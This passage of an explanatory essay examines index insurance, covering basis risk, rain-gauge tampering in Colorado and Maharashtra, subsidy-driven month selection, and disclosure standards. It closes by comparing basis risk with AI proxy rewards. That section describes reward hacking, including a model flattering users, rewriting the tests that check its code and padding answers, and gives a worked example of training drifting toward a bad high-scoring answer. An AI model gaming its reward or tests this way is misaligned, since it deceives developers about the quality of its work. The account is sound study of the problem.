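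One farmer gains less by manipulating an area-yield index when the index covers more farms. Suppose the average yield is already below the trigger, and a farmer with one hectare hides 100 kilograms of grain and sells it privately. In a village of 25 such farms, the average falls by 4 kilograms a hectare, so each farmer's payout rises by the value of 4 kilograms. In a zone of 5,000 farms, it rises by the value of 20 grams, which is hardly worth the trouble. But if all 5,000 farmers hid 100 kilograms, each would gain the value of 100 kilograms, just as if everyone in the village did it, so a large zone protects the insurer only because it is hard to organise so many people.

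This assumes that officials measure every farm, but in practice they weigh the crop on sample plots. If they use four plots, anyone who can falsify one plot's result controls a quarter of the index, however large the zone is. A contract based on a single rain gauge is even more exposed, because every payout in the area depends on one instrument.

### Cake pans over rain gauges

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers from Springfield in south-eastern Colorado, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make the official record show less rain than had fallen. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado), the conspirators tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to collect federal crop insurance. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached and tipped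 over the buckets that caught the rain.

The Colorado Sun explains that rain entering these gauges runs into a small bucket, which tips and sends an electrical signal for each hundredth of an inch. If a metal disc covers the opening, the bucket never tips, and the station reports no rain, even during a storm. The conspirators deliberately created upside basis risk this way, because a rancher whose grass still gets the rain can have a good season and also collect an insurance payout.

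The pasture programme estimates rainfall for each grid square from several stations, so blocking one gauge lowers the index less than it lowers that gauge's reading. The conspirators still committed fraud, but they had to tamper with many gauges, which left more evidence. By the end of April 2017, technicians had filed more than a dozen repair reports from towns in Colorado and Kansas. They had found cut wires, plugged funnels, a hole punched in a rain collector and a cake pan over the gauge in Springfield.

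Weather service staff had also noticed storms that left no rain in the gauges, but at first they suspected faulty equipment. They learned the cause after crop insurance investigators, who had seen warning signs in the claims, contacted them in early 2017. Even so, the conspirators had collected about $3 million by the end of June. Ranchers who knew nothing of the scheme may have received payouts too, because their land lay in the same grid squares.

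Punishment took much longer. A grand jury indicted Esch and Jagers in 2023, and in 2024 Esch served two months in prison and Jagers served six. They agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims and another $3.1 million in restitution. A farmhand who had helped with the tampering and later extorted money from Esch filed a whistleblower suit. He died before the settlement, and his estate received about $500,000 of it.

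This kind of fraud seems to be rare. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office at the time, told The Colorado Sun that she had seen no other case in 31 years. But successful tampering looks like a drought, so nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed. The farmhand said the scheme had been running since at least 2010. Prosecutors looked into earlier years but were restricted by the statute of limitations. The Department of Agriculture reviewed a sample of 2022 crop policies and reported no fraud-related errors, but a check of policies and payments could easily miss a covered gauge, because the claim would match the official rainfall.

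Ordinary crop insurance is also open to fraud. A couple in North Carolina threw ice cubes into their tomato fields, beat down the plants and photographed the damage to pass it off as hail. They had to fake damage to their own crop, whereas tampering with a gauge can trigger payouts on every policy that depends on it.

### Ice on the sensors

The Indian state of Maharashtra has had several suspected cases of weather station tampering. Deccan Herald reports that people in Jalgaon district placed blocks of ice on station instruments three times in 2019 to lower the temperature readings. At a station in Shrigonda, the rain gauge showed medium to heavy rain from 28 August to 2 September, but the other readings were inconsistent with rain. Agriculture officials concluded that someone had tampered with the gauge to trigger payouts for excess rainfall on fruit and vegetable crops, and the police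 opened a case.

The state's agriculture department then planned to install nearly 2,100 cameras to protect its stations. Weather officials in Colorado considered only a fence around the Springfield site. Guarding every gauge in the western United States would be impractical because the gauges are scattered over a huge area and some are on volunteers' land.

Comparing readings is a cheaper safeguard against tampering. The Shrigonda case came to light because the suspected tampering affected only one kind of reading. Readings can also be checked against neighbouring stations, as in a recent Paris case that involved betting rather than insurance. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the evening of 15 April 2026, after the air had begun to cool, the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in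 12 minutes. The reading settled bets on the day's highest temperature, and one trader on Polymarket, a prediction market, made more than $21,000. The spike stood out in a comparison with another Paris sensor published by NPR (2026). The French weather service filed a complaint with the police, but the investigation had not established what happened.

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies index insurance for clients at the airport, was among those who reported the strange readings. The case matters to insurers because an honest buyer's payout can depend on a station that someone else has a reason to heat. Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a different airport within days. An insurer can't switch stations as easily, because a new one may be further from the farms or have different weather, which changes the buyers' basis risk.

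Comparisons between stations also work less well for rain than for temperature. If a gauge stays dry while its neighbours fill up, someone may have put a pan over it, or the storm may have missed it. Where stations are sparse, the insurer may have no nearby gauge to compare it with.

Satellites avoid this problem because nobody can physically tamper with them. Grazing can change how green the land looks, but one household's herd makes little difference across a whole division. However, satellites can also miss real losses, such as the empty soybean pods in Madhya Pradesh.

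### Disputed data and missing orchards

An insurer can receive wrong data even when the weather station works correctly. In 2012, crops did badly in Churu, a district of Rajasthan, but the insurer ICICI Lombard refused to pay because data from the private company that ran the weather stations showed normal temperature and humidity. According to Down To Earth, farmers had kept their own copies of the readings from the same stations, and these didn't match the insurer's data.

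The state government asked a national meteorological institute in Pune to compare them with its own data. The institute's figures agreed with the farmers' copies, and ICICI Lombard paid 2.5 billion rupees. Nobody investigated why the two sets differed, so it is unknown whether someone altered the data deliberately or made a mistake. The discrepancy favoured the insurer, whereas the tampering in Colorado and Maharashtra was meant to increase payouts.

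The farmers could prove their case because the stations stored 24 hours of readings, which gave them time to copy the numbers. The insurer then switched to another data company, whose stations showed only the current reading and stored nothing. The new company may have been more reliable, but farmers could no longer check its readings.

The American pasture programme involves a similar compromise. Carlson, Walters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Risk Implications from the Selection of Rainfall Index Insurance Intervals* that its rainfall figure for a grid square is an estimate that nobody can trace back to a single station. The estimate is therefore harder to manipulate, but also harder for a rancher to verify with a gauge. In April 2026, the USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced a change of data source for this and other programmes, partly to improve transparency and access.

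Applicants can give false information too. An index contract pays without an inspection, so the insurer may never learn whether the crop exists. Bima Bazaar's *Alarm bells as crop insurance claimed on fake farms, orchards in Maharashtra* describes a landowner who filed a freedom-of-information request in November 2022 about a claim for a sweet lime orchard on his land, where he grew no sweet limes. Another man had allegedly used an un-notarized lease to insure the nonexistent orchard. The file also contained photographs with location data, so that safeguard had failed too.

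At a commercial price, someone who insured an orchard that doesn't exist would lose money on average. But at the subsidised prices of India's earlier weather scheme, they would get back about 130 rupees on average for every 100 they spent on the insurance.

The central government responded by ordering officials to visit and verify every crop insured under the weather scheme in Maharashtra. Allegations of false applications came from several districts but gave no total, so the share that were false is unknown. Checking that an orchard exists is much cheaper than assessing its losses, because one visit can serve for years.

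### Buying when the pasture already looks poor

Other ways of exploiting an index are legal. Droughts that kill livestock often build up over several seasons, so the state of the pasture on the day of sale helps predict the next payout. The Marsabit index included the greenness of the land before the sale because this improved its predictions of herd losses. But the insurer and its reinsurer kept the premium the same whether the land was green or brown.

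Jensen and colleagues studied what households bought in four sales periods between 2010 and 2012. Demand was higher when satellites showed poor pasture. The land was far less green than usual before the drought season of late 2011, which triggered payouts in every area. They estimate that this made a household about 3 percentage points more likely to buy, and that buyers took out about 5 percent more cover. The increase was noticeable but modest, given that roughly one household in six bought insurance in an average sales period.

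In an invented example, a unit of cover pays 1,000 shillings, with a 30 percent chance of a payout after poor pasture and a 10 percent chance after good pasture. If both conditions are equally common and households buy the same amount of cover after each, the fair premium is 200 shillings. If instead 17 percent of households buy after good pasture and 20 percent buy after poor pasture, and each household in the second group takes 5 percent more cover, the average payout per unit is about 211 shillings. The insurer would have to raise the premium by about 5 percent. If households bought only after poor pasture, the average payout would be 300 shillings, and the premium would have to rise by half.

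But herders didn't behave like careful speculators. Those who said they expected worse pasture than normal were less likely to buy, even though adding such expectations to the satellite data improved predictions of the index. Jensen and colleagues suggest that these herders were worried about their own grazing land, which may not follow the division's average. Some may also have been saving cash for a hard season. The greenness result comes from only four divisions and four sales periods, so a few unusual seasons could have heavily influenced it.

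Selection also occurred between places. The insurer grouped the five divisions into two price regions, so herders in a safer division paid more than their risk justified and helped subsidise those in a riskier one. There was some evidence that demand was higher in divisions where more animals died. Since 2013, newer versions of the insurance have not grouped divisions this way.

Insurers usually guard against people buying on a forecast by closing sales before the season begins. In Marsabit, the insurer planned to sell only in the two months before each rainy season. That shuts out buyers who wait to see whether the rains arrive, but herders can still see whether the pasture is already dry before they buy. Varying the premium with greenness would help, though herders would still know things that the satellite data don't show.

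American ranchers have to choose their pasture insurance early, by 15 November, but they may still be able to forecast rainfall using El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that affects rainfall months later. *Climate Effects on Rainfall Index Insurance Purchase Decisions* concludes that ranchers may get higher returns if they choose which months to insure based on the current phase of El Niño rather than on average rainfall.

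### Insuring the months that pay best

The pasture programme lets ranchers insure winter months when little grass is growing. It measures rainfall as a percentage of normal, so in a normally dry month a tiny shortfall is enough for a payout. At one Nebraska research ranch, Carlson and colleagues calculated that a shortfall of 0.058 inches (1.5 millimetres) in November and December would trigger a payment at the 90 percent coverage level. In May and June, the shortfall would have to be 0.763 inches (19 millimetres).

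Frequent payouts don't make insurance a bargain if the premium reflects them. The bargain comes from the subsidy, which is a percentage of the premium. With E for the expected payout and a fair premium equal to E, the government pays 51 percent at the highest coverage level:

rancher's average gain = E − 0.49E = 0.51E

If summer cover has an expected payout of $10 an acre, the rancher gains $5.10 a year on average. If winter cover has an expected payout of $16, the gain is $8.16. A rancher who wants the largest subsidy should therefore choose the months with the highest expected payouts, whether or not the payouts arrive when grass is short.

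Carlson and colleagues used forage records from two ranches, covering 12 years at one and 15 at the other, to test six combinations of months. They measured risk as the variance of net income.

| Months insured | Effect on risk, central ranch | Effect on risk, eastern ranch |
|---|---|---|
| January–February and November–December | Raised it most | Raised it |
| January–February and May–June | Raised it | Lowered it most |
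| April–May and June–July | Lowered it most | Lowered it |
| May–June and July–August | Lowered it | Lowered it |
| August–September and October–November | Raised it | Raised it |
| September–October and November–December | Lowered it slightly | Raised it |

Insuring only the winter raised risk at both ranches. It also produced the highest average income at the eastern ranch and the second highest at the central one. The records are short and the results for some combinations differ between the ranches, but the results from both suggest that insuring the growing season reduces risk.

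Oklahoma State University Extension's *Evaluation of Rainfall-Index Pasture, Rangeland and Forage Crop Insurance Program* gives ranchers separate advice for reducing risk and for taking advantage of the subsidies. To reduce risk, it recommends insuring spring and summer months and choosing the lowest available "productivity factor", a setting that scales the insured value per acre. To maximise income, it recommends November to February and the highest factor, 150 percent. Above a factor of 89 percent, the insurance makes income more variable than it would be without insurance, even when the rancher picks the months that reduce risk.

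Fuller's *Participation and Interval Selection in Pasture Rangeland and Forage Insurance* examines which months American ranchers chose to insure between 2016 and 2024. Cover outside the growing season became more common, but growing-season months still accounted for most policies and insured acres. Ranchers as a group received more in payouts than they paid in premiums every year. Net payouts for off-season months didn't show the same upward trend as participation, and Fuller concludes that off-season cover brings negligible long-term benefit compared with insuring the growing season.

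That conflicts with the Oklahoma advice, but the Oklahoma researchers used one state's past rainfall to look for the most profitable policy, while Fuller added up what ranchers across the country received. Buying a winter policy also doesn't prove that a rancher was chasing the subsidy, because winter moisture can feed spring grass in some soils, although Carlson and colleagues doubt that it does much good on the sandy ground of their two ranches.

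Telling ranchers about the problem may not change their choices. In an experiment with livestock farmers in the eastern United States, Davidson and Goodrich (2023, *Nudge to insure*) found no evidence that an informational nudge affected which months the farmers picked. Presenting the insurance as a way to manage forage losses did make farmers more likely to enrol.

Cho and Brorsen, in *Evaluation of RI-PRF Crop Insurance Program Design*, instead propose restricting cover to the periods when forage grows and limiting the productivity factor to between 25 and 70 percent. Carlson and colleagues also argue that an agency with a duty to provide effective risk management would drop the combinations of months that raise risk. But a ban on winter months would also rule out pairing January–February with May–June, the combination that reduced risk most at the eastern ranch. A fixed subsidy per acre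 would be less restrictive. If premiums were fair, the average gain would then be the same whichever months a rancher chose, so the subsidy would no longer be a reason to prefer winter.

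## What were buyers told about basis risk?

American ranchers who insure the winter months to collect a bigger subsidy have usually worked out how payouts are calculated. Smallholders have much less information, and the word "insurance" may lead them to expect money after any bad harvest.

### A derivative with an insurance label

International accounting rules treat a contract as insurance only if the policyholder must suffer some harm before it pays. A rainfall contract pays on the gauge reading alone, so, as Clarke points out, the rules class it as a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on a price or a measurement. American accounting rules do the same. Farmers nevertheless bought these contracts as "weather indexed insurance", often from well-meaning institutions.

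In their 2014 study of Marsabit, Jensen, Barrett and Mude warned that organisations that promote index insurance without measuring basis risk might "inadvertently peddle lottery tickets under an insurance label" (quoted by Morsink and colleagues). The description fits some contracts better than others. It came close to fitting the Indian weather products, whose payouts were only weakly related to bad harvests.

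Insurance regulators define insurance differently from accountants. *Uncertain waters* (Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira, 2024) explains that a contract counts as insurance if the buyer stands to lose from the event and the trigger is closely correlated with that loss. Regulators in the United States also require proof that a loss occurred, though not of its size, and have accepted drone footage or a text message. The proof requirement makes the contract look more like insurance, but it only prevents payments to people who lost nothing. A farmer whose crop is ruined still gets no money if the index doesn't trigger a payment.

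### Lessons and games

Teaching farmers about the product has had modest results. In the Indian trial, two extra hours of training raised purchases for a year but did not improve scores on a later test. Livestock insurance like Marsabit's had been on sale in the Borena zone of southern Ethiopia since 2012, but herders surveyed there in 2021 averaged 1.7 out of 9 on questions about it. Only a fifth of them could read, so few could have read a leaflet explaining it.

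A game can let farmers experience a missed payout before they risk real money. *Measuring the Impact of Educational Insurance Games on Index Insurance Take-up* (Vasilaky, Diro and colleagues) tested one with 400 Ethiopian households in 2010. The game taught both the benefits and the limits of index insurance, and the researchers chose at random who would play. Everyone in the villages could then buy a real policy, and the players were significantly more likely to do so. The later journal version, *Can Education Unlock Scale?* (Vasilaky, Diro and colleagues, 2020), stresses that the programme was unsubsidised, so a subsidy doesn't explain the sales.

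Hearing about the limits evidently didn't put these farmers off. But a rise in sales could mean that they understood the contract better, or just that the game was good advertising. Norton, Osgood and colleagues report a similar randomised trial in *Do Experimental Games Increase Take-up Rates for Index Insurance?* and say they didn't try to estimate how many farmers ought to buy.

The content of the training also matters. In the Ethiopian trial by Dercon and colleagues, training leaders in sharing basis risk raised take-up. These leaders learned about basis risk together with something they could do about it.

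Daniel Osgood, one of the researchers behind the games, also worked with Ethiopian farmers on the design of the index. Farmers name the years they remember as bad, and the designers check whether the index would have paid out in those years. The designers learn which losses matter, and farmers see which remembered disasters the contract would have missed. The game trial can't show how much this helped, because players and non-players were offered the same policy, which local communities had helped to design. A proper test would offer some villages a jointly designed index and others an ordinary one.

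### A ten-year record of payouts

Under India's public weather scheme, most farmers had to buy insurance and state governments chose the insurer, so insurers had little reason to make their contracts easy to understand. Clarke and colleagues thought a farmer was unlikely to know even roughly what a policy would have paid in recent years. They proposed that every contract state what it would have paid in each of the past ten years, using records from its own weather station. Farmers could then compare the payouts with the harvests they remembered. Clarke and colleagues cite a pilot in Ethiopia in which this kind of disclosure improved farmers' understanding.

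An insurer could exploit the rule by choosing a contract whose past results happen to look good. Suppose it drafts 20 unrelated contracts, each with a 20 percent chance of paying in any year. By luck alone, two or three of them would probably show four or more payouts in the past ten years, and the insurer could sell only those. Clarke and colleagues foresaw this problem but thought the benefits of disclosure would outweigh it. A short record that happens to contain no disasters can also make a sound contract look useless.

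The same paper mentions reports that some insurers set their prices from old weather records, then closed sales early when the latest forecast made payouts look likely and kept them open longer when it didn't. A buyer could not have learned this from a ten-year record.

### Advice not to buy

A farmer can understand the contract and still struggle to work out how much to buy. *Tailoring Advice and Incentives to Enhance Consumer Welfare from Catastrophic Drought Insurance* (Barrett, Gidey and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of personal advice on 2,416 herding households in 240 Borena villages. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its figures may change.

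The researchers measured each herder's attitude to risk, herd size and expectations of losses and payouts. They put these into Clarke's four-outcome model and calculated the share of the herd worth insuring. If that share was zero, the advice was not to buy. Short picture-based videos about fictional herders explained the reasoning. In a third of the villages, herders received no advice and the sales agents earned their normal commission. In another third, herders received advice but the agents still earned commission on sales. In the rest, agents earned most when customers followed the advice exactly, even if that meant buying nothing.

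Advice had no detectable effect on purchases or welfare when agents earned commission on sales. When the agents' pay depended on following the advice, purchases fell by 1 percentage point, or about 12 percent. The share of herders who bought against advice fell by a quarter, and the expected benefit to those advised not to buy rose by 46 percent.

Neither group's knowledge of the insurance improved, so better understanding can't explain the result. Advice lowered herders' trust in the agents, however the agents were paid. Zhao and Morsink (2025), in *Agent Incentives to Maximize Profits and Social Welfare*, have registered another trial, which pays agents for sales, renewals or what their customers know.

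### What a contract would have to pass

Farmers can't judge a seed by looking at it, so governments test how well seed germinates before it goes on sale. Carter and Chiu (2018), in *A Minimum Quality Standard to Ensure Index Insurance Contracts Do No Harm*, propose similar tests for index insurance. A contract meets their minimum standard if a farmer's expected utility is higher with it than without insurance:

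expected utility of (income − premium + payout) > expected utility of income

Expected utility gives extra weight to money in bad seasons. *Evaluating the quality of remote sensing products for agricultural index insurance* (Kenduiywo, Carter and colleagues, 2021) notes that standard measures of fit don't directly account for how an index's errors affect the people it insures.

The test uses the full premium, regardless of who pays it. Carter and Chiu also want subsidised insurance to help farmers more than the same money in cash would. The figures below illustrate both comparisons for the invented farmer with wealth of 150 and a possible loss of 100. They are certainty equivalents, calculated with a premium multiple of 1.2 and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2.

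| | Insuring 21% of the loss (premium 8.4) | Insuring all of it (premium 40) |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 90 | 90 |
| Insurance, farmer pays | 92 | 53 |
| Insurance, donor pays | 103 | 127 |
| Cash equal to the premium | 101 | 139 |

The small policy passes both tests and the large one fails both, although they have the same index and price per unit. A certificate therefore means little unless it includes the amount of cover. The farmer would be better off with the cash than with free full insurance, even though the insurance looks generous at 127.

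Contracts can also fail the test because they miss too many losses. In one example from Carter's slides, *Index Insurance Quality*, the farmer is better off without insurance once the failure rate approaches 50 percent, which Carter does not consider high for a rainfall contract. The slides also consider rice farmers in northern Tanzania who earn about $1,400 a hectare. Because that income is risky, a guaranteed $1,225 would be worth as much to them. Of the contracts compared, a satellite index with an audit did best and met the standard.

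The test requires data on household income or consumption as well as yields and the index. Collecting this data from about 600 households in Nepal cost roughly $15,000, which is cheap for a national scheme but expensive for a pilot with a few hundred customers. Insurance that passes the test on average may still not benefit some households, such as the herders in Marsabit whose losses were mostly individual.

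### Has any regulator adopted the standard?

In 2018 the American aid agency USAID set up a voluntary scheme, QUIIC (Quality Index Insurance Certification), run by the University of California, Davis, and a mapping centre in Nairobi. It offers to certify contracts in eastern and southern Africa if they meet a minimum standard of leaving a family no worse off than it would be without insurance. The scheme encourages governments and donors to ask for its certificate but doesn't name any that require it. The AMA Innovation Lab has made the same standard the first of 14 indicators in a tool for judging what a contract is worth to customers.

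QUIIC says that index insurance products "are not regulated in any country". That is too strong, since Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira list Uganda, Colombia and several other jurisdictions with specific rules for them. But rules about what may be sold are different from a test of whether buyers benefit. Most of the 12 insurance authorities they surveyed in 2024 had no specific requirements for choosing an index. (The survey covered disaster insurance for households and small businesses, not farm insurance.)

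A draft rule that Chile published in September 2024 went further. It would require insurers to submit an actuarial report showing how the index relates to probable damage, and it would let the regulator ban the marketing of a policy. An insurer could meet that requirement and still charge so much, or leave so many losses unpaid, that customers would be better off without the policy. No regulator appears to have adopted Carter and Chiu's test.

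### What Italian firms said

Basis risk also worries buyers who can read a contract and pay for advice. D'Apolito, Pampurini and Quaranta (2026), in *Basis Risk and the Adoption of Parametric Insurance among Italian SMEs*, sent questionnaires to 3,000 small and medium-sized firms, received 447 replies and analysed 362. Parametric insurance is another name for index insurance. Basis risk appeared in 52.7 percent of responses on why firms had never bought it, and not knowing that such insurance existed or how it worked appeared in 30.4 percent.

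Firms that said they had received adequate information had 75 percent higher odds of holding a policy, after adjusting for size, past losses and other characteristics. That would raise a one-in-three chance of holding one to about 47 percent. But the survey asked about information and coverage at the same time, and firms usually learn about a policy when they buy it, so the purchase may be why they had the information. The questionnaire listed "basis risk too high" as an answer without defining the term, although half the firms said they hadn't received adequate information about the product.

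D’Apolito and colleagues also found that firms with higher basis risk were less likely to buy. They measured it as the damage a firm reported over five years minus the damage expected in its area, without comparing either with a payout. Their model separately adjusts for past damage. Among firms with equal past damage, a higher score on this formula simply means a lower expected loss in the area, so the result may show only that firms in safer places buy less insurance. (The published scores run from about −0.15 to 1.27, although the formula is in euros, so some unexplained rescaling must have taken place.)

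The sample is also unusual, because about 35 percent of the firms had bought parametric insurance, while the paper puts national take-up below 10 percent. The researchers acknowledge that firms with recent losses may have been more likely to reply. They conclude that information programmes, better technology and regulation could ease the problem of basis risk. Information can help a firm decide whether to accept basis risk, but it doesn't reduce it.

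### Does frankness cost too many sales?

Sellers can object that talking about missed payouts will scare people away from contracts that would help them. Those people could lose a real benefit. Carter (2018), in *Minimum Quality Standards for Agricultural Index Insurance*, cites evidence that insured farmers in Ghana, India and Mali invested 20 to 30 percent more. The Borena trial also offers some support for the objection. When agents earned commission, herders who already distrusted them bought less after receiving advice, but only if the advice was to buy.

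The opposing argument is that a surprise does more damage later. In the Indian state of Nagaland, a pilot scheme paid nothing after heavy rain and floods because the threshold was too high. On Bali, cover for the tourism industry paid nothing after a volcanic eruption in 2018 because too little ash fell, though cancelled trips had cost businesses heavily. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira report that failures like these undermined confidence in the product. QUIIC says farmers tend to drop their policies after a contract fails, but gives no figures. In Borena, 45 percent of households had bought the insurance at some point and 30 percent had given it up, but these figures don't show how many left because of an unpaid loss.

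To settle the question, researchers would have to follow informed and uninformed buyers through a season in which the index missed a disaster, then compare how many in each group renewed. The game trials measured initial purchases, and the Borena trial measured expected benefits. For now, the game trials are the best evidence that sellers can explain the insurance's limits without losing customers.

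Fewer sales do harm only if the contract would have helped the people who turned it down, and sellers rarely check whether it would have. Columbia SIPA's *Building Farmer Resilience* (2026) observes that investors have a clear mandate to track profits and the share of premiums paid out. In Zambia's 2022 drought, farmers got back only about a third of the premiums, while profitable benchmark products paid out two to four times their premiums. The government then reconsidered how the insurance was structured.

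## How far does the comparison with AI reward signals hold?

AI developers, like investors in index insurance, tend to rely on what they can measure. They want a model to give truthful and useful answers, but nobody can carefully judge every answer during training, so they train it on a score.

### How a model learns from a score

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person or a program scores the attempt. This score is the proxy reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

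*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ways to produce a reward signal. Developers can ask people to choose the better of two answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as scores. An AI judge can replace the people, which is cheaper but brings in the judge's own blind spots. For mathematics and programming, developers can use automatic tests that check the final answer or run the code. These tests are objective but narrow, so a model that guesses the right answer scores as well as one that works it out.

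Reward hacking is when an AI system raises its proxy reward without improving the target outcome, or while making it worse. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a model settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. For example, a model might flatter the user, rewrite the tests meant to check its code, or write longer answers because raters tend to prefer them.

### Matching the parts

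The comparison with basis risk is an argument made here, not an established result. The parts correspond as follows.

| Index insurance | AI training |
|---|---|
| Index, such as rainfall at a station | Proxy reward, such as the share of tests passed |
| The farmer's loss | Target outcome: the quality of the work |
| Downside basis risk: a loss without a payout | Good work marked down |
| Upside basis risk: a payout without a loss | Bad work rewarded |

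The two errors are also calculated the same way. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as the true quality of an answer minus its proxy reward, and the basis error is the loss minus the index. A positive number in either case means that the measure was lower than the true value.

But insurance and training differ in which error is more dangerous. A farmer fears a ruined crop with no payout, while an undeserved payout is welcome. In training, undeserved rewards do more damage because the model can learn to earn them again. If a test passes an empty program, training makes empty programs more common, whereas wrongly failing a correct program means the model misses a chance to learn from good work.

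### Passive errors and a search for errors

Most basis risk arises without farmers influencing the index. A storm can miss the rain gauge whether or not anyone has bought insurance, and the index's past errors are a reasonable guide to its future ones as long as the climate and the crops stay much the same. Training, by contrast, changes a model's answers in order to raise the reward, so a reward signal that was accurate for the old answers may be inaccurate for the new ones.

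*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can answer a question in three ways. It gives a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time, and a bad one that scores well 2 percent of the time. The three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, which would be excellent for a crop index.

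Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the mix of answers that maximises the reward after the penalty gives each answer a share proportional to:

original share × e^(proxy reward ÷ β)

Applying this formula to the three answers gives the following results.

| Penalty (β) | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
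|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training yet | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Light training improves quality because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With a weaker penalty, the bad answer takes over because its reward is slightly higher. The average reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

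### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen.

The regressional effect arises because a high score usually reflects both quality and a favourable error, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks a large error. This happens to an insurer who tries 100 candidate indices and keeps the one that best matches past harvests. The match with AI is close, because a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer makes the same kind of choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in their simple model a higher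 score still means higher quality on average.

In the extremal effect, a measure that works in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. The satellite model that underestimated the worst rice losses in Tanzania is only a weak counterpart, because the weather caused those extremes, whereas in AI training, pursuing a higher score leads the model towards unusual answers, which may be absent from the reward model's training data.

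Causal effects arise when people act on a measure and change its relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a wind-speed model to place windmills, where enough windmills in one area would change the wind. Insurance has few such effects because insurers don't try to change the rainfall. But insured farmers may invest more, which could make their crops differ from those in the records used to build the index. The Malawian farmers' switch to faster-ripening maize broke the link between index and loss, but there is no evidence that they switched because of the insurance.

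The adversarial effect requires someone with different aims, and insurance has strong examples, such as the covered rain gauges in Colorado. American ranchers who insure winter months for the larger subsidy are another, although they falsify nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Reward hacking looks similar, because developers reward a score and the model finds a way to raise it that they hadn't considered. But the model doesn't need an aim of its own, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including a trick the model first found by accident.

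### When more optimisation begins to hurt

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why true performance can rise and then fall. They study an agent that acts in a small simulated world by following a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

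A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point the same way, they rank every policy identically, and their rankings differ more as the angle between them widens.

Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 60 degrees. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises because the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face of the shape and has to follow it. If the face turns the path another 40 degrees away from the true reward, the angle becomes 100 degrees and each further step along the face lowers the true reward. If the face turns the path only 20 degrees, the angle becomes 80 degrees and the true reward keeps rising.

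Each turn also slows the growth of the proxy reward, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop when:

gain in proxy reward per unit of movement < sin(θ) × gain when moving straight in the proxy's direction

In the example, sin(60°) is 0.87. After a 20-degree turn, training can safely continue because the proxy still grows at 94 percent of its original rate, but after a 40-degree turn the rate is 77 percent, which is below 87 percent, so training should stop.

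Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated worlds such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. They generated random pairs of rewards and blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. The experiments produced 30,400 data points in all, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Because nobody had designed these proxies to capture a real goal, that figure isn't an estimate for language models. The researchers also cite earlier work by Gao and others that found the same rise and fall in language models, with a gentler decline when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

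The stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that θ allows. If the real angle is wider than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating θ requires independent evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgements, much as an insurer needs records of actual losses to know how far an index can be wrong.

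### How rare, large errors spoil the top scores

A different result concerns what happens when someone picks only the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

They mostly assume that the error ξ is independent of the goal G, and ask whether, among the top scorers, a higher score still indicates better work. The answer depends on how common very large errors are.

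Suppose each piece of work has a quality between 0 and 1, its score is its quality plus an error, and only pieces that score at least 4 are kept. A worthless piece then needs an error of at least 4 to pass, while a perfect one needs an error of at least 3. Which of the two scores higher after passing depends on how far large errors typically exceed the minimum needed.

| Distribution of errors | Average excess over the minimum | Correlation between score and quality among top scores |
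|---|---|---|
| Normal (very large errors are extremely rare) | Smaller when the minimum is higher | Positive, but slowly falls towards zero |
| Exponential | The same for any minimum | Zero |
| Power law (very large errors are much more common) | Grows in proportion to the minimum | Negative |

For a power law with an exponent of 3.5, the average excess over the minimum is the minimum divided by 1.5. The worthless pieces that pass therefore score 4 + 4/1.5, or about 6.7, on average. The perfect ones that pass average 4 + 3/1.5, or 6, so a higher score among passing pieces is now a sign of worse work.

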